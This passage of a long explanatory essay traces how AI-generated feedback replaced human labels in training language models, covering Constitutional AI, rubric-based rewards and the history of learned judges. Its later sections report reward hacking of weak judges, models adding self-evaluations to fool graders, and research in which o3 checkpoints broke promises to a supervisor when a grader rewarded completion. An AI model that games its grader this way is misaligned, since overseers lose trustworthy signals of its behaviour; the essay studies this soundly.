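1. The assistant agrees to help and recommends an app, which doesn't exist.
2. A written instruction asks it to identify ways in which its reply is harmful, unethical or illegal. It writes that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be against the law.
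3. A second instruction asks it to remove the harmful content. The new reply advises against the hacking and warns of legal trouble.
4. The program joins the original request to the new reply, leaving out the first reply and the critique. This becomes a training example.

The researchers wrote 16 principles, each a pair of instructions. The program revised every reply four times, drawing a principle at random for each revision. It did this for 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. People had written 42,496 of these prompts, and a language model had written the rest. The researchers then trained a fresh language model to imitate the revised replies, along with ordinary helpful ones.

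The first revision usually removed most of the harm, but the critiques were often inaccurate. In an example about shoplifting, the second critique described the revised reply as perfect, and the fourth described it as possibly too intense for young children, though the user had never mentioned children. One of the 16 principles concerns young children, so the program had probably drawn that one for the fourth critique. For large models, skipping the critique and asking directly for a revision worked almost as well. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques partly because they might make the model's reasoning easier to follow.

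### Second phase: labels from a model

The revised assistant now writes two replies to each harmful prompt. Suppose that, for the wifi request, reply A politely refuses and suggests asking the neighbour for the password, while reply B refuses and accuses the user of being a criminal. A separate language model, called the feedback model, reads the request, both replies and a principle, such as one asking which reply is less harmful. The text ends with "The answer is:", and the program looks up the probabilities of "(A)" and "(B)" as the next words. The label is:

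q = P(A) / [P(A) + P(B)]

If the probabilities are 0.32 and 0.08, then *q* is 0.8. This is a soft label, because it records how strongly the feedback model favours A. The preference model learns from it through a version of the Bradley-Terry loss with a term for each reply:

loss = −q log σ(r(A) − r(B)) − (1 − q) log σ(r(B) − r(A))

With a *q* of 0.8, the loss is smallest when A scores about 1.39 points more than B, because σ(1.39) is 0.8. Soft labels like this one worked much better than hard labels, which would set *q* to 1 here and make the loss keep falling as the gap widened, even if the feedback model had only slightly preferred A.

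The feedback model was normally a language model with no preference training, given a few worked examples with each question. The researchers also tried a helpful assistant that reasoned step by step before choosing. It usually named one option at the end of its reasoning, so the probabilities it assigned to the options were close to 0% or 100%. Training on these probabilities produced more extreme replies, and the researchers got the best results by limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60%.

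The feedback model made 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness, one for each prompt. The researchers combined these with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, so the feedback model supplied about 57% of the labels. They trained a single preference model on all the labels. The rest of the procedure was the same as in RLHF, with the preference model providing the reward for reinforcement learning.

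### Results

Crowdworkers talked to pairs of assistants and chose the better reply at each turn, and the researchers converted the choices into Elo scores. Elo is the Bradley-Terry model on another scale, where a lead of 100 points means being preferred 64% of the time. The assistants trained with AI feedback were more harmless than equally helpful assistants trained with human feedback, and they were almost never evasive. When the feedback model reasoned step by step, the resulting assistant seemed slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful.

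These results don't show that a model judges harm better than people do. Crowdworkers in the final test were told to prefer a thoughtful reply to an evasive one when both were equally harmless. The human harmlessness labels dated from before that instruction, so the older assistant had learned a different standard from the one used in the test. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) calls *Constitutional AI* the first effort to explore RLAIF, but points out that it did not directly compare human and AI feedback. *Constitutional AI* does show that researchers could train a model to a new standard without collecting new human labels for harm.

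Training for too long also led to over-optimisation. Assistants responded too harshly to harmful requests, or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their replies. The researchers rewrote some of the principles in response. One published version instructs the feedback model to avoid replies that are "too preachy, obnoxious, or overly-reactive".

### What people still supplied

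People made the helpfulness comparisons. They had also trained the starting assistant, which wrote the first replies, critiques and revisions, to be helpful through ordinary RLHF. The researchers wrote the principles, which they say they chose in a fairly ad hoc way, and the worked examples that showed the models what to do. The feedback model learned what counts as harmful from its pretraining text, much of which people had written.

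Bai and colleagues expected that a later version could also do without the human labels for helpfulness. But they wrote that their ultimate goal was to make human supervision more efficient, not to remove it. They warned that developers who need less human feedback might release systems that people have not observed closely enough.

### What was new

Several of *Constitutional AI*'s answers to the opening section's six questions had precedents. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues had used a learned judge to make preference labels for text that no person had rated, and used those labels to train a generator. *Constitutional AI* was behind much older work on when to collect judgments. The Illinois system of 2005 and the Cambridge restaurant system of 2016 kept collecting them as the search or the policy progressed, whereas Anthropic's feedback model made its comparisons before reinforcement learning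 began. The researchers left repeated labelling for future work.

The other two questions ask whether the criterion was in words and whether the judge was general-purpose. The closest earlier systems had these features only in part:

| | Peng and colleagues (2020) | Schick and colleagues (2021) | *StyleGAN-NADA* (2021) | *Constitutional AI* (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the judge assessed | Single sentences | Single sentences | Images | Pairs of replies to a request |
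| Did its verdicts train the generator? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Was the criterion in words? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Was the judge general-purpose? | No | Yes | Only for images | Yes |

*StyleGAN-NADA* (2021) is the strongest evidence that training on a written criterion did not begin with Anthropic. A user describes the kind of picture they want, and CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, guides the training of an image generator towards that description. The user needs no example pictures. However, CLIP can only measure how well a picture fits a description, so it can't judge which of two replies to a request would do less harm.

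The December 2022 method was therefore new in its combination of features. A general-purpose language model judged whole replies in context against a written standard, and its judgments trained a system that could write any kind of text. The scale was also new for improving an assistant, and Lambert calls the method the earliest documented large-scale use of synthetic data for RLHF. Gao and colleagues had generated 100,000 comparisons two months earlier, but to study over-optimisation.

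### A change of kind or of degree

One argument for calling RLAIF a change of degree is that little of the training loop changed. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes RLAIF as replacing the probability that a person prefers one response with the probability that a model does. The rest of the mathematics can stay the same. Even in Anthropic's version, an ordinary preference model scored the policy's outputs, and it was not given the principles. A sceptic could add that the feedback model is just a borrowed judge with very broad training, since its standards also come from human writing.

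The argument for calling this a change in kind is that the judge's standard is written down as principles. The judge can apply a different principle to every pair of replies, and anyone can read the principles and object to them. Bai and colleagues argue that nobody can understand or summarise the combined effect of tens of thousands of human labels, even when the labels are public. They also expected judging by written principles to work for tone, style or personality.

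A language model could also judge using knowledge it had not learned from ratings, unlike a judge fitted only to ratings of jazz melodies or telephone calls. Scott Alexander (2023), in *Constitutional AI: RLHF On Steroids*, considers the objection that the method resembles a perpetual motion machine, because a model should not be able to teach itself more ethics than it started with. He answers that a language model can write a good essay against racism and still give racist answers, so its behaviour does not reflect all it has learned about ethics, and training on its own judgments brings its behaviour closer to what it has learned.

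General-purpose models had only recently become good enough to provide preference labels, which probably explains more of the change in 2022 than any new idea about training. *Analyzing the Limits of Self-Supervision in Handling Bias in Language* (2021) tested whether language models could recognise bias in online comments from a description of the task. In some settings they did worse than guessing, and a description phrased as a question worked less well than no description. By March 2023, *Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) had used GPT-3's judgments directly as the reward for agents in negotiation games, based on a written description or a few examples.

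*Constitutional AI* made only a modest change to the training loop. Its feedback model was a new kind of judge if the written principles determined its verdicts, but the paper gives little evidence that they did. Many of the 16 principles nearly paraphrase one another, and using more of them in the first phase had no significant effect on how harmless the revisions were. Schick and colleagues had found that large models could recognise "toxic language" reasonably well without a definition, so Anthropic's feedback model may have relied mostly on what it already associated with the word "harmful". The best evidence that the wording mattered is that the assistant's replies seemed less harsh after the researchers rewrote the principles, but they judged this by reading samples and did not measure it.

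## Model judges in training since 2023, and what the older work foresaw

*Constitutional AI* left open how a model's labels compare with people's when both follow the same standard. Lee and colleagues at Google tested this in 2023 in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They trained one summariser on human preference labels and another on labels from a language model, both starting from the same supervised fine-tuned model. People preferred the human-labelled version to the starting model 73% of the time, and the model-labelled version 71% of the time. Training on model labels still helped when the labeller was the same model as the starting policy. Leaving out the reward model and using the language model's scores directly during training worked better still. Lee and colleagues estimated that a label from a model cost less than a tenth as much as one from a person.

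The use of model labels soon spread. According to Lambert, the generation of language models that included GPT-4, released in 2023, was the first reliable enough to judge text. UltraFeedback, a collection of model-labelled preferences, then helped popularise direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan and colleagues had one model write four answers to each prompt and score them out of five according to written instructions. They then used DPO to train it to prefer its highest-scoring answer to its lowest, and repeated the process with the improved model. After two rounds, its judgments matched human rankings about 82% of the time, up from 79%. Its answers also scored higher in tests graded by GPT-4, but they had become more than twice as long, so it is hard to tell how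 much of the gain came from better content.

### Where laboratories use model judgments

Models have largely replaced people in writing the example answers that language models are trained to imitate. The evidence is more mixed for preference labels. Academic studies find that labels from models work about as well as labels from people, but Lambert reports that leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

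Many judges now write out their reasoning before they give a score. In 2025, several groups trained judges to do this well, in works such as *J1* and *RM-R1*. Such a judge takes more compute to run than a reward model, but it produces an explanation that a person can check.

Some models review their own work. Lambert describes how Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, trained its coding model Composer 2.5 partly by having it check its own attempts against a list of common bugs. Other researchers have used a model's confidence in its answer as the reward. This method needs no judge, but it rewards a confident mistake as much as a confident correct answer.

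Laboratories also use a stronger model's word probabilities as feedback, a method called on-policy distillation. The policy (the student) writes an answer, and each word receives this score:

score = log P(word according to the teacher) − log P(word according to the student)

If the student gives a word a probability of 0.10 and the teacher gives it 0.30, the score is log 3, or about 1.1, and training makes the word more likely. If the teacher gives it 0.02, the score is about −1.6. The teacher serves as a judge although nobody trained it to rate anything. In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues found that an imitative summariser's probabilities were useless for choosing between good summaries. Today's teachers are much better at their tasks than that summariser was, and some specialise in mathematics or programming.

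### A written rubric as the reward

Where a program can check an answer, developers often don't need a judge. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a mathematical answer earns 1 if it matches the known solution and 0 if it doesn't, and code earns its reward by passing tests. Medical advice has no such check. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, replaced it with a checklist for each question. They work at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. Their method has four steps:

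1. A strong language model reads a question and a reference answer and writes a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria. It labels each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid.
2. The policy, a small open model called Qwen2.5-7B, writes 16 answers to the question.
3. A judge, GPT-4o-mini, decides whether each answer meets each criterion. The reward is the total weight of the criteria met, divided by the total weight of all the criteria.
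4. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each answer's reward with the average for the 16. It makes above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely.

The group average does the work of the adaptive critic in older methods, by showing whether an answer did better than expected.

One question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but correcting the acidity too quickly is risky, so the reference answer is to start with about 150 mEq. Suppose answer A recommends 150 mEq and shows the calculation, while answer B recommends the full 780 at once.

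| Criterion | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq in the first four hours | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | No | No |
| Shows how to get 780 before reducing the dose | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Notes that the acidosis is severe | 0.3 | No | No |
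| Mentions the risk of correcting too quickly | 0.9 | No | No |
| **Reward** | | **3.4 / 5.3 = 0.64** | **1.7 / 5.3 = 0.32** |

B could harm the patient but still earns a third of the marks. If the other answers in its group were worse, training would make B more likely.

Gunjal and colleagues got their best results by giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single mark from 1 to 10, which avoids fixed weights. In one comparison they trained on 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and tested on another 1,000.

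| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge gives a mark without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge compares the answer with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

The model needed a good answer to write a good rubric, which means much of the expertise still came from outside the judge. In the main experiments, GPT-4o-mini supplied the training rewards and also graded the final answers, so the gains could partly reflect its biases. On a multiple-choice science test, which is a better check because the right answers are known, policies trained with rubrics scored up to 7% higher, in relative terms, than policies trained on the judge's marks alone.

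Developers also combine rubrics with checkable answers. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes a study in which combining the two worked better than using either alone. Another study used rubrics to penalise bad reasoning in mathematics, because checking only the final answer would accept a correct result reached by a faulty argument.

### Cheap judgments and longer training

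Johanson and Poli's auto rater of 1998 made 250 ratings for every human one. Rubric training relies on model judgments much more heavily. The medical dataset from Gunjal and colleagues has about 20,000 questions with an average of 7.5 criteria each. At 16 answers per question, one pass through it produces about 320,000 answers, and judging every criterion separately takes about 2.4 million verdicts. People could not supply that many at a reasonable cost, so the older finding that a model judge makes far longer training affordable still holds.

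Whether the extra training helps depends on the judge. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained the same small policy with two judges, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger but more expensive GPT-OSS-120B. They then checked the results with a panel of three leading models from different companies and with HealthBench.

With the weaker judge, the policy's HealthBench score peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain. With the stronger judge, the score was still rising when training ended, at 0.316. The weaker judge's own scores rose throughout, so they did not show when to stop training. Gao and colleagues described this pattern with a formula in 2022. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that developers often choose weak judges partly because of cost. The saving makes long training possible, but a weak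 judge can make that training counterproductive.

They found a warning sign that needs no second judge. At intervals during training, they had the policy write answers with the rubric in its instructions, then removed the rubric and measured how probable the same answers were under the policy. The closer this probability was to the probability with the rubric, the more the policy had learned to write as if it had the rubric. In every run, this closeness peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. Developers could therefore use it to judge roughly when to stop training, though the evidence comes from small models and one run per setting.

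### Whether judges still fail on unfamiliar outputs

In 2019 AutoJudge gave high scores to empty and repetitive replies because its training data included no ratings of such replies. A general-purpose language model has learned from a wide range of text, so few answers are entirely unlike anything it has processed. When it is used as a judge in training, its errors follow a different pattern from AutoJudge's.

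Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous check, and calculated the share that all three panel models rejected. With GPT-4o-mini, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it did not rise and stayed between 15% and 28%.

The researchers sorted about 53,000 of these errors by cause. In 36%, the judge had accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion. On the bicarbonate question, for example, it might credit an answer that used the patient's weight but ignored his blood values. In 35%, it had credited something the answer only implied or left out. In the rest, it had accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic in place of the specific point. These proportions hardly changed during training. The policy led the judge to make more of the ordinary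 errors it had made from the start, and did not need to find strange text that confused it.

The older kind of failure still occurs when developers fit a judge to a narrow set of examples. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), engineers adjusted a judge's instructions until its verdicts matched human labels 80% of the time on 15 directories of code, but with the same instructions it matched only 51.9% on the full set of 54 repositories. This was the same kind of overfitting, even though the engineers had changed only the wording and had not retrained the model. An automatic optimiser then exploited the great weight the judge gave to certain keywords by adding a standard introduction full of them to every explanation.

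### Agreement measured before training

GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria for answers written by the untrained policy, but many of those criteria were easy to judge. During training, at least 39% of the credits that the policy newly earned from GPT-4o-mini were wrong, from the first check onward. Training rewards any change that turns a "no" into a "yes", and some of the easiest changes to make are ones that the judge wrongly accepts.

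*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses the problem as a sum:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

Random noise in a judge's scores tends to average out over many answers, but training can keep increasing the effect of a bias. Suppose a judge adds 0.02 to the score for every extra paragraph. If people's favourite answers are usually two paragraphs longer than the alternatives, the judge will agree with people quite often. Training can then raise the score by 0.2 by adding ten more paragraphs, without improving the answer. Testing agreement on ordinary answers can't show how far training could raise the score this way.

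A constant bias is fairly harmless because it raises every score equally. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) therefore describes a test for a growing gap between the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. Every 20 steps, both judges score the same answers to unfamiliar questions, and the researchers track how far the training judge overrates the policy.

Even a judge that applies the rubric correctly may reward the wrong thing. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare a policy's medical answers from before and after it was trained with the stronger judge. With the rubric, the panel models preferred the trained policy's answer on 85.8% of questions. Without it, they preferred the untrained policy's answer on 78.4%. After training, completeness rose by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

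The rubrics help explain this, because about 90% of their weight was for what an answer should contain and only 9% was for being correct or avoiding something. It is easy to list the facts that a good answer includes but hard to list every way of being misleading or long-winded. OpenAI's 2019 summariser learned to copy for a similar reason.

Models supplied all of these verdicts. The panel agreed with medical and science experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another, but this was measured on single criteria. The preference for the untrained policy rests on overall judgments, and the panel models may simply favour shorter answers. A comparison by doctors would be stronger evidence. Still, the experiment shows that high agreement on each criterion does not guarantee a better answer overall, which supports the older warning against treating agreement as proof that a reward is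 safe.

Researchers are trying several remedies. Rubric Dropout removes some criteria at random at every step, so the policy never trains on quite the same rubric twice. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a way to repair faulty rubrics before training begins. With either method, a person or a model still has to identify what a rubric has left out.

### Asking people about doubtful cases

In 2016 Su and colleagues' restaurant system asked callers for their opinion only when its judge was unsure, which was less than a fifth of the time. Xu and colleagues applied a similar idea to language models in *RLTHF* (2025). A language model labelled every preference pair, a reward model trained on those labels helped find pairs that were probably mislabelled, and people corrected those. On two standard datasets, this method needed only 6% to 7% of the human labelling to match training on human labels alone.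 Asking people only about doubtful cases can therefore save a lot of work when those cases are easy to find.

A judge's uncertainty may not show which of its judgments are wrong. The Cambridge judge missed about half of the failed calls it decided alone, because it was confident when it was wrong. The judge that reasoned step by step in *Constitutional AI* gave probabilities close to 0% or 100%, which leaves few uncertain cases to send to people. A judge that credits an answer for covering part of a criterion may also give no sign of uncertainty.

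People can also be unsure about the same cases. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced AI safety researchers rated research proposals and then discussed their disagreements in pairs. Before discussion, their preferences agreed an estimated 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After discussion, agreement was 68% among preferences held with strong confidence. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others came from misreading a proposal. If a model refers its hardest cases to people, a quick human label may therefore add little, and a careful one takes longer because it requires a discussion.

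Lambert's account suggests that laboratories mostly divide the work by type of task instead. Models supply data where they are more reliable than people, while people establish the correct answers for tests and work on tasks at the limit of what models can do.

### Judging research proposals

*TASTE* also measures how well models judge such tasks. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals where researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five. They estimate that another researcher would agree with the recorded preference 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, did so 60% of the time, and most others were close to chance.

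With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so even Fable 5's result is barely distinguishable from guessing. Fable 5 scored higher, at 69%, on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. When both answered the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how directly each proposal answered it. The human figure is also an estimate, made by combining scores from different researchers. A more common measure gave 83% but covered only 50 of the pairs.

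Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance as judges here, although both were among the leading models on general tests of agents. If a laboratory used these verdicts as the reward for training a model to write research proposals, it would be training the model mostly on noise or on the judge's biases.

On the medical rubrics, by contrast, the better judges agreed with the panel on over 90% of criteria. Checking whether an answer mentions a particular dose is much easier than predicting which of two projects will teach researchers more. A rubric can replace that kind of prediction with simple checks only if somebody already knows what a good answer contains.

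### Policies that reason about their judge

The chatbot trained on AutoJudge found the judge's weaknesses by trial and error. A modern language model can also reason about what its grader is likely to reward. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) calls this reasoning "verbalized metagaming" when a model writes it out before answering. Anthropic has reported that versions of Claude Opus 4.8 from early in training speculated about what a grader would check and adjusted their answers accordingly.

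Such reasoning doesn't show how much the grader matters to the model's behaviour, and a model may take the grader into account without mentioning it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a more direct test. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one training run without safety training.

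They made two copies of each version and trained each copy on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, the preferences were reversed. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. If a model ignores its grader, training on documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task should not make it break more promises.

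| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version followed the grader far more closely. The researchers found a similar upward trend across 14 coding tests where the conflict was over harmless matters, such as which quotation marks to use, though the strength of the trend varied from test to test. Behaviour changed comparatively little during the run when the documents set users against developers and did not mention a grader. In a separate experiment, an open model trained to cheat on tests became much more sensitive to the grader's supposed preferences, and the average shift rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

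These results concern graders of every kind, including simple programs, so they don't show that model judges cause the problem. Safety training might also reduce it in released models. But a model that behaves well because it expects a grader to reward good behaviour will score well in training and in most tests, which won't show what it would do without a grader. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reports one commentator's impression that the released model GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is an opinion, not a measurement, but it describes the behaviour that Højmark and colleagues expect more reinforcement learning to produce.

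Before 2022, policies could exploit a judge's errors, but they had no description of the judge to reason about.

### When the judge and the policy are related

Older systems also kept the judge separate from the policy. OpenAI's reward model and policy started as copies of the same language model but were then trained for different tasks. In self-rewarding training, one model both writes the answers and scores them. If it has learned something false, it may repeat the error in an answer and then score that answer highly. The nearest early case is Samuel's checkers program, which corrected its own scoring formula, but Samuel had given it a fixed goal, which a model scoring its own essays lacks unless its developers add one.

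Changing the standard is also much easier now. Deriu and Cieliebak had to retrain AutoJudge to try to correct it, whereas today a developer can add a sentence to the written standard. Mahmoud and colleagues describe work by He and colleagues, who found that models were adding long evaluations of their own answers to fool the judge, and proposed extra criteria against it. In the rubric method, a language model writes most of the criteria and can write a new set for every question. Having separate sets seems to matter, because Gunjal and colleagues got worse results with one general list for all questions. The drawback is that nobody is likely to read 20,000 rubrics, and the advantage of a written standard is that people can read it and object.

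The judges are now themselves trained partly on model feedback. Anthropic has used such feedback for its Claude models since *Constitutional AI*, and Claude Opus 4.6 was on the three-model panel that checked the medical answers. Leike and colleagues warned in 2018 that small mistakes might grow along a chain of models that help evaluate one another. There is little direct evidence yet on whether this happens, but the medical experiments give some reason for concern. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as GPT-OSS-120B, yet the two models, both from OpenAI, made almost the same mix of errors. If models from other companies share those weaknesses, a panel of three will miss errors that three independent judges would catch.

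## Whether the earlier work influenced the later

Model judges still fail in ways that researchers had recorded by 2019, but the resemblance alone doesn't show that anyone learned from the older systems. An older system counts as an influence, and not just a precedent, only if there is a documented link between it and the later work. Reference lists are the easiest place to look for one.

Four papers make up the main line of work from RLHF to Constitutional AI, and Tom Brown and Dario Amodei co-wrote all four. The table shows which earlier work each paper cites. A dash means the earlier work had not yet appeared.

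| Earlier work | Christiano and colleagues (2017) | Ziegler and colleagues (2019) | Askell and colleagues (2021) | Bai and colleagues (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER, and Akrour's preference-based learning | Yes | No | No | No |
| Interactive evolution with human judges | Yes | No | No | No |
| The model judges of Baluja, Biles, Johanson and Poli, and Llorà | No | No | No | No |
| *PARADISE*, ELVIS and the Cambridge dialogue systems | No | No | No | No |
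| The 2017 paper on human preferences | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate and iterated amplification (2018) | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The translation experiments of Nguyen and of Kreutzer | – | Yes | No | No |
| The 2019 paper on GPT-2 | – | – | No | No |
| The norm classifier used to train GPT-2 (2020) | – | – | No | No |

### Debts that the authors acknowledge

The 2017 list covers the widest range of older work. It includes Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures, and a 2006 paper by Machwe and Parmee on adding machine learning to interactive evolutionary design. Christiano and colleagues mention these in half a sentence, as examples of optimising for human preferences outside reinforcement learning. Of the works they cite, Machwe and Parmee's paper is the closest to the networks that took over from human judges in the 1990s.

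The link to spoken dialogue is a little stronger. The list includes the 2012 study by Sugiyama and others, in which people ranked dialogues, and a 2016 paper by El Asri, Pietquin and others on learning rewards from scores. Pietquin, who had worked on rewards for dialogue systems since at least 2012, also read a draft of the 2017 paper. Its authors therefore knew of some research on dialogue rewards before they published, though they cite neither *PARADISE* nor the Cambridge group.

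A paper's statement of where its method came from is better evidence of influence than a mention under related work, which shows only that its authors knew of the earlier work when they finished writing. Christiano and colleagues write that their way of asking for comparisons closely follows a 2012 paper by Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli. Those three had tested their method with "synthetic" feedback drawn from their own statistical model, so they used a simulated labeller five years before the synthetic oracle.

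Ziegler and colleagues likewise credit the 2017 paper for their use of human choices, and Jaques and others for the drift penalty. They also list two earlier projects that trained models of coherence on existing text and used the models' scores as rewards: Wu and Hu (2018) for summaries, and Cho and others (2019) for longer passages.

In translation research, Kreutzer and colleagues cite both TAMER and the 2017 paper as earlier cases of fitting a reward function to human feedback and then training on it. They compare their reward model's design to that of the networks used in adversarial translation, which suggests that text discriminators influenced at least one reward model. They also point out that translation researchers already had models that estimated the quality of a translated sentence but had not used them to train translation systems directly, mostly because they had built the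 models to predict how much editing a translation would need.

Peng and colleagues describe their debt most plainly. They say they replaced the reward model of the 2019 GPT-2 work with a classifier of social norms, so their experiment descends from that work. But neither Anthropic paper cites Peng and colleagues, so on this evidence their experiment was a precedent for Constitutional AI but did not influence it. Both projects descend from OpenAI's work on human preferences.

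Askell and colleagues say the closest approach to their use of website data is Delphi, a model trained in 2021 as a general ethical critic. They also tested their models on a set of ethics questions by Hendrycks and others, but don't cite the text-game experiments in which Hendrycks and others used a moral judge.

The reference list in *Constitutional AI* has only 26 entries. The oldest date from 2017, and 15 are from 2022. Bai and colleagues describe three earlier projects on natural-language critique and feedback as very similar to their first phase. They also note that their principles resemble the way DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow divided harmlessness into separate areas. They cite debate and amplification for the general aim of using AI to help supervise AI, but they don't name an earlier system in which a model supplied the preference labels.

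### What a missing citation can show

A missing citation doesn't prove ignorance of the earlier work. Neither Anthropic paper cites the 2019 GPT-2 work, although Brown and Amodei helped write it. The 2022 reference list also omits Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper, although the preference model used a version of their formula. Authors often cite a recent paper that contains an idea instead of the work that introduced it. The sociologist Robert K. Merton called the extreme case "obliteration by incorporation", in which an idea becomes so familiar that people stop naming its source.

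How much a missing citation counts depends on how reliably authors cite what they use. Suppose we think there is a 20% chance that a team drew on some older work. Suppose also that teams cite such work 90% of the time if they used it and 5% of the time if they didn't. If the citation is missing, the chance that they used it falls to:

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 2.6%

If teams cite half of what they use, the chance falls only to about 12%. These figures are invented, but the missing GPT-2 citation suggests that 90% is too high a citation rate for Anthropic's papers. Checking four lists also provides less evidence than four independent checks would, because authors who leave out a work once may well leave it out again.

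*PARADISE* and the evolutionary judges probably had little or no direct influence on RLHF, though someone may have heard of them in a lecture or from a colleague. A further reason to think so is that the main parts of RLHF have documented sources elsewhere. The basic approach came from Akrour, the way of asking for comparisons from Wilson, the scoring formula from Bradley and Terry, and the drift penalty from Jaques. This leaves no distinctive part that only *PARADISE* or the auto rater would explain.

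### Three published histories

Histories of the field also leave out much of this older work, partly because their authors had different purposes.

In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) trace the belief that someone can measure human preferences and maximise the result. They begin with Aristotle's discussion of preferences, the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662, which advised weighing a good or an evil by its probability, and Bentham's attempt to calculate pleasure and pain. They then turn to utility theory, the control theory of the 1950s and modern reinforcement learning. They want to expose the assumptions that RLHF inherited, such as the idea that choices between pairs are an adequate basis for human values. They mention feedback from language models only in passing.

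This history covers a long period, but it goes from theory to present practice without discussing the dialogue systems or evolutionary artists that had already fitted models to people's judgments. Lambert and colleagues do note that papers on RLHF rarely mention inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from an agent's behaviour, although the two are closely related. They attribute this mainly to the engineering path that led researchers to a stable version of RLHF. If so, even a closely related field can go uncited because the people who built the working system arrived at it by a different path.

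Kaufmann and colleagues start much later, dating the modern method to the two papers of 2011, though they mention work from 2001 onwards in which agents learned directly from human rewards. They concentrate on research after 2017 because an earlier survey by Wirth and others had covered the years before. They cover robots and games as well as language models, but only methods in which human feedback is the sole source of truth about the goal. Applied strictly, that rule excludes a judge whose standard comes from written principles and its own pretraining. The rule suits a survey of human feedback, but readers tracing the origins of AI feedback will need other sources.

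Lambert's textbook is mainly a guide to current methods, and its account of large-scale AI feedback begins with *Constitutional AI*. That is reasonable for a book about training language models, but a reader could easily conclude that nobody had tried anything similar before.

### How the names affected the story

A search for "RLHF" would not have found the early work. Kaufmann and colleagues credit the term to publications from 2021 and 2022, including one by Askell and colleagues. Before then, researchers had called their learned judges performance functions, auto raters, synthetic fitness, reward estimators and reward predictors. Someone who knew one of these terms was unlikely to find papers that used the others, which may explain some of the missing citations.

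In *Beyond human data*, an article in his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert argued that Anthropic had confused people by introducing the terms Constitutional AI and RLAIF at the same time. Constitutional AI was a way of making a language model less harmful, while RLAIF was a general method that could have many other uses. Normally, he wrote, a paper on the general method would have come first, followed by one applying it to language models. Because the two arrived together, people treated them as the same thing and assumed that RLAIF was complicated. He attributed the unusual order to Anthropic being both a safety research organisation and a startup, with the paper meant to share safety research, not to promote a general method.

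Lee and others at Google published the general paper later in 2023. But Lambert's account of the normal order raises the question of why none of the older experiments had already served as that paper. The 2019 runs with a sentiment classifier contained the main steps, but they were presented as a test of RLHF and given no name of their own.

Lambert proposed a broader name, reinforcement learning from computational feedback (RLCF), for any training that uses a computed measure of success as the reward. His examples included whether code passes its tests and whether a classifier rates text as less toxic. He was surprised by how few attempts he had come across, and named only one RLCF project, which trained models not to reveal private information. Yet translation systems trained on BLEU, GPT-2 trained on a norm classifier and the Cambridge dialogue system would all fit his definition. He may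 have meant only recent work on large language models, but he evidently wasn't thinking of the older experiments.

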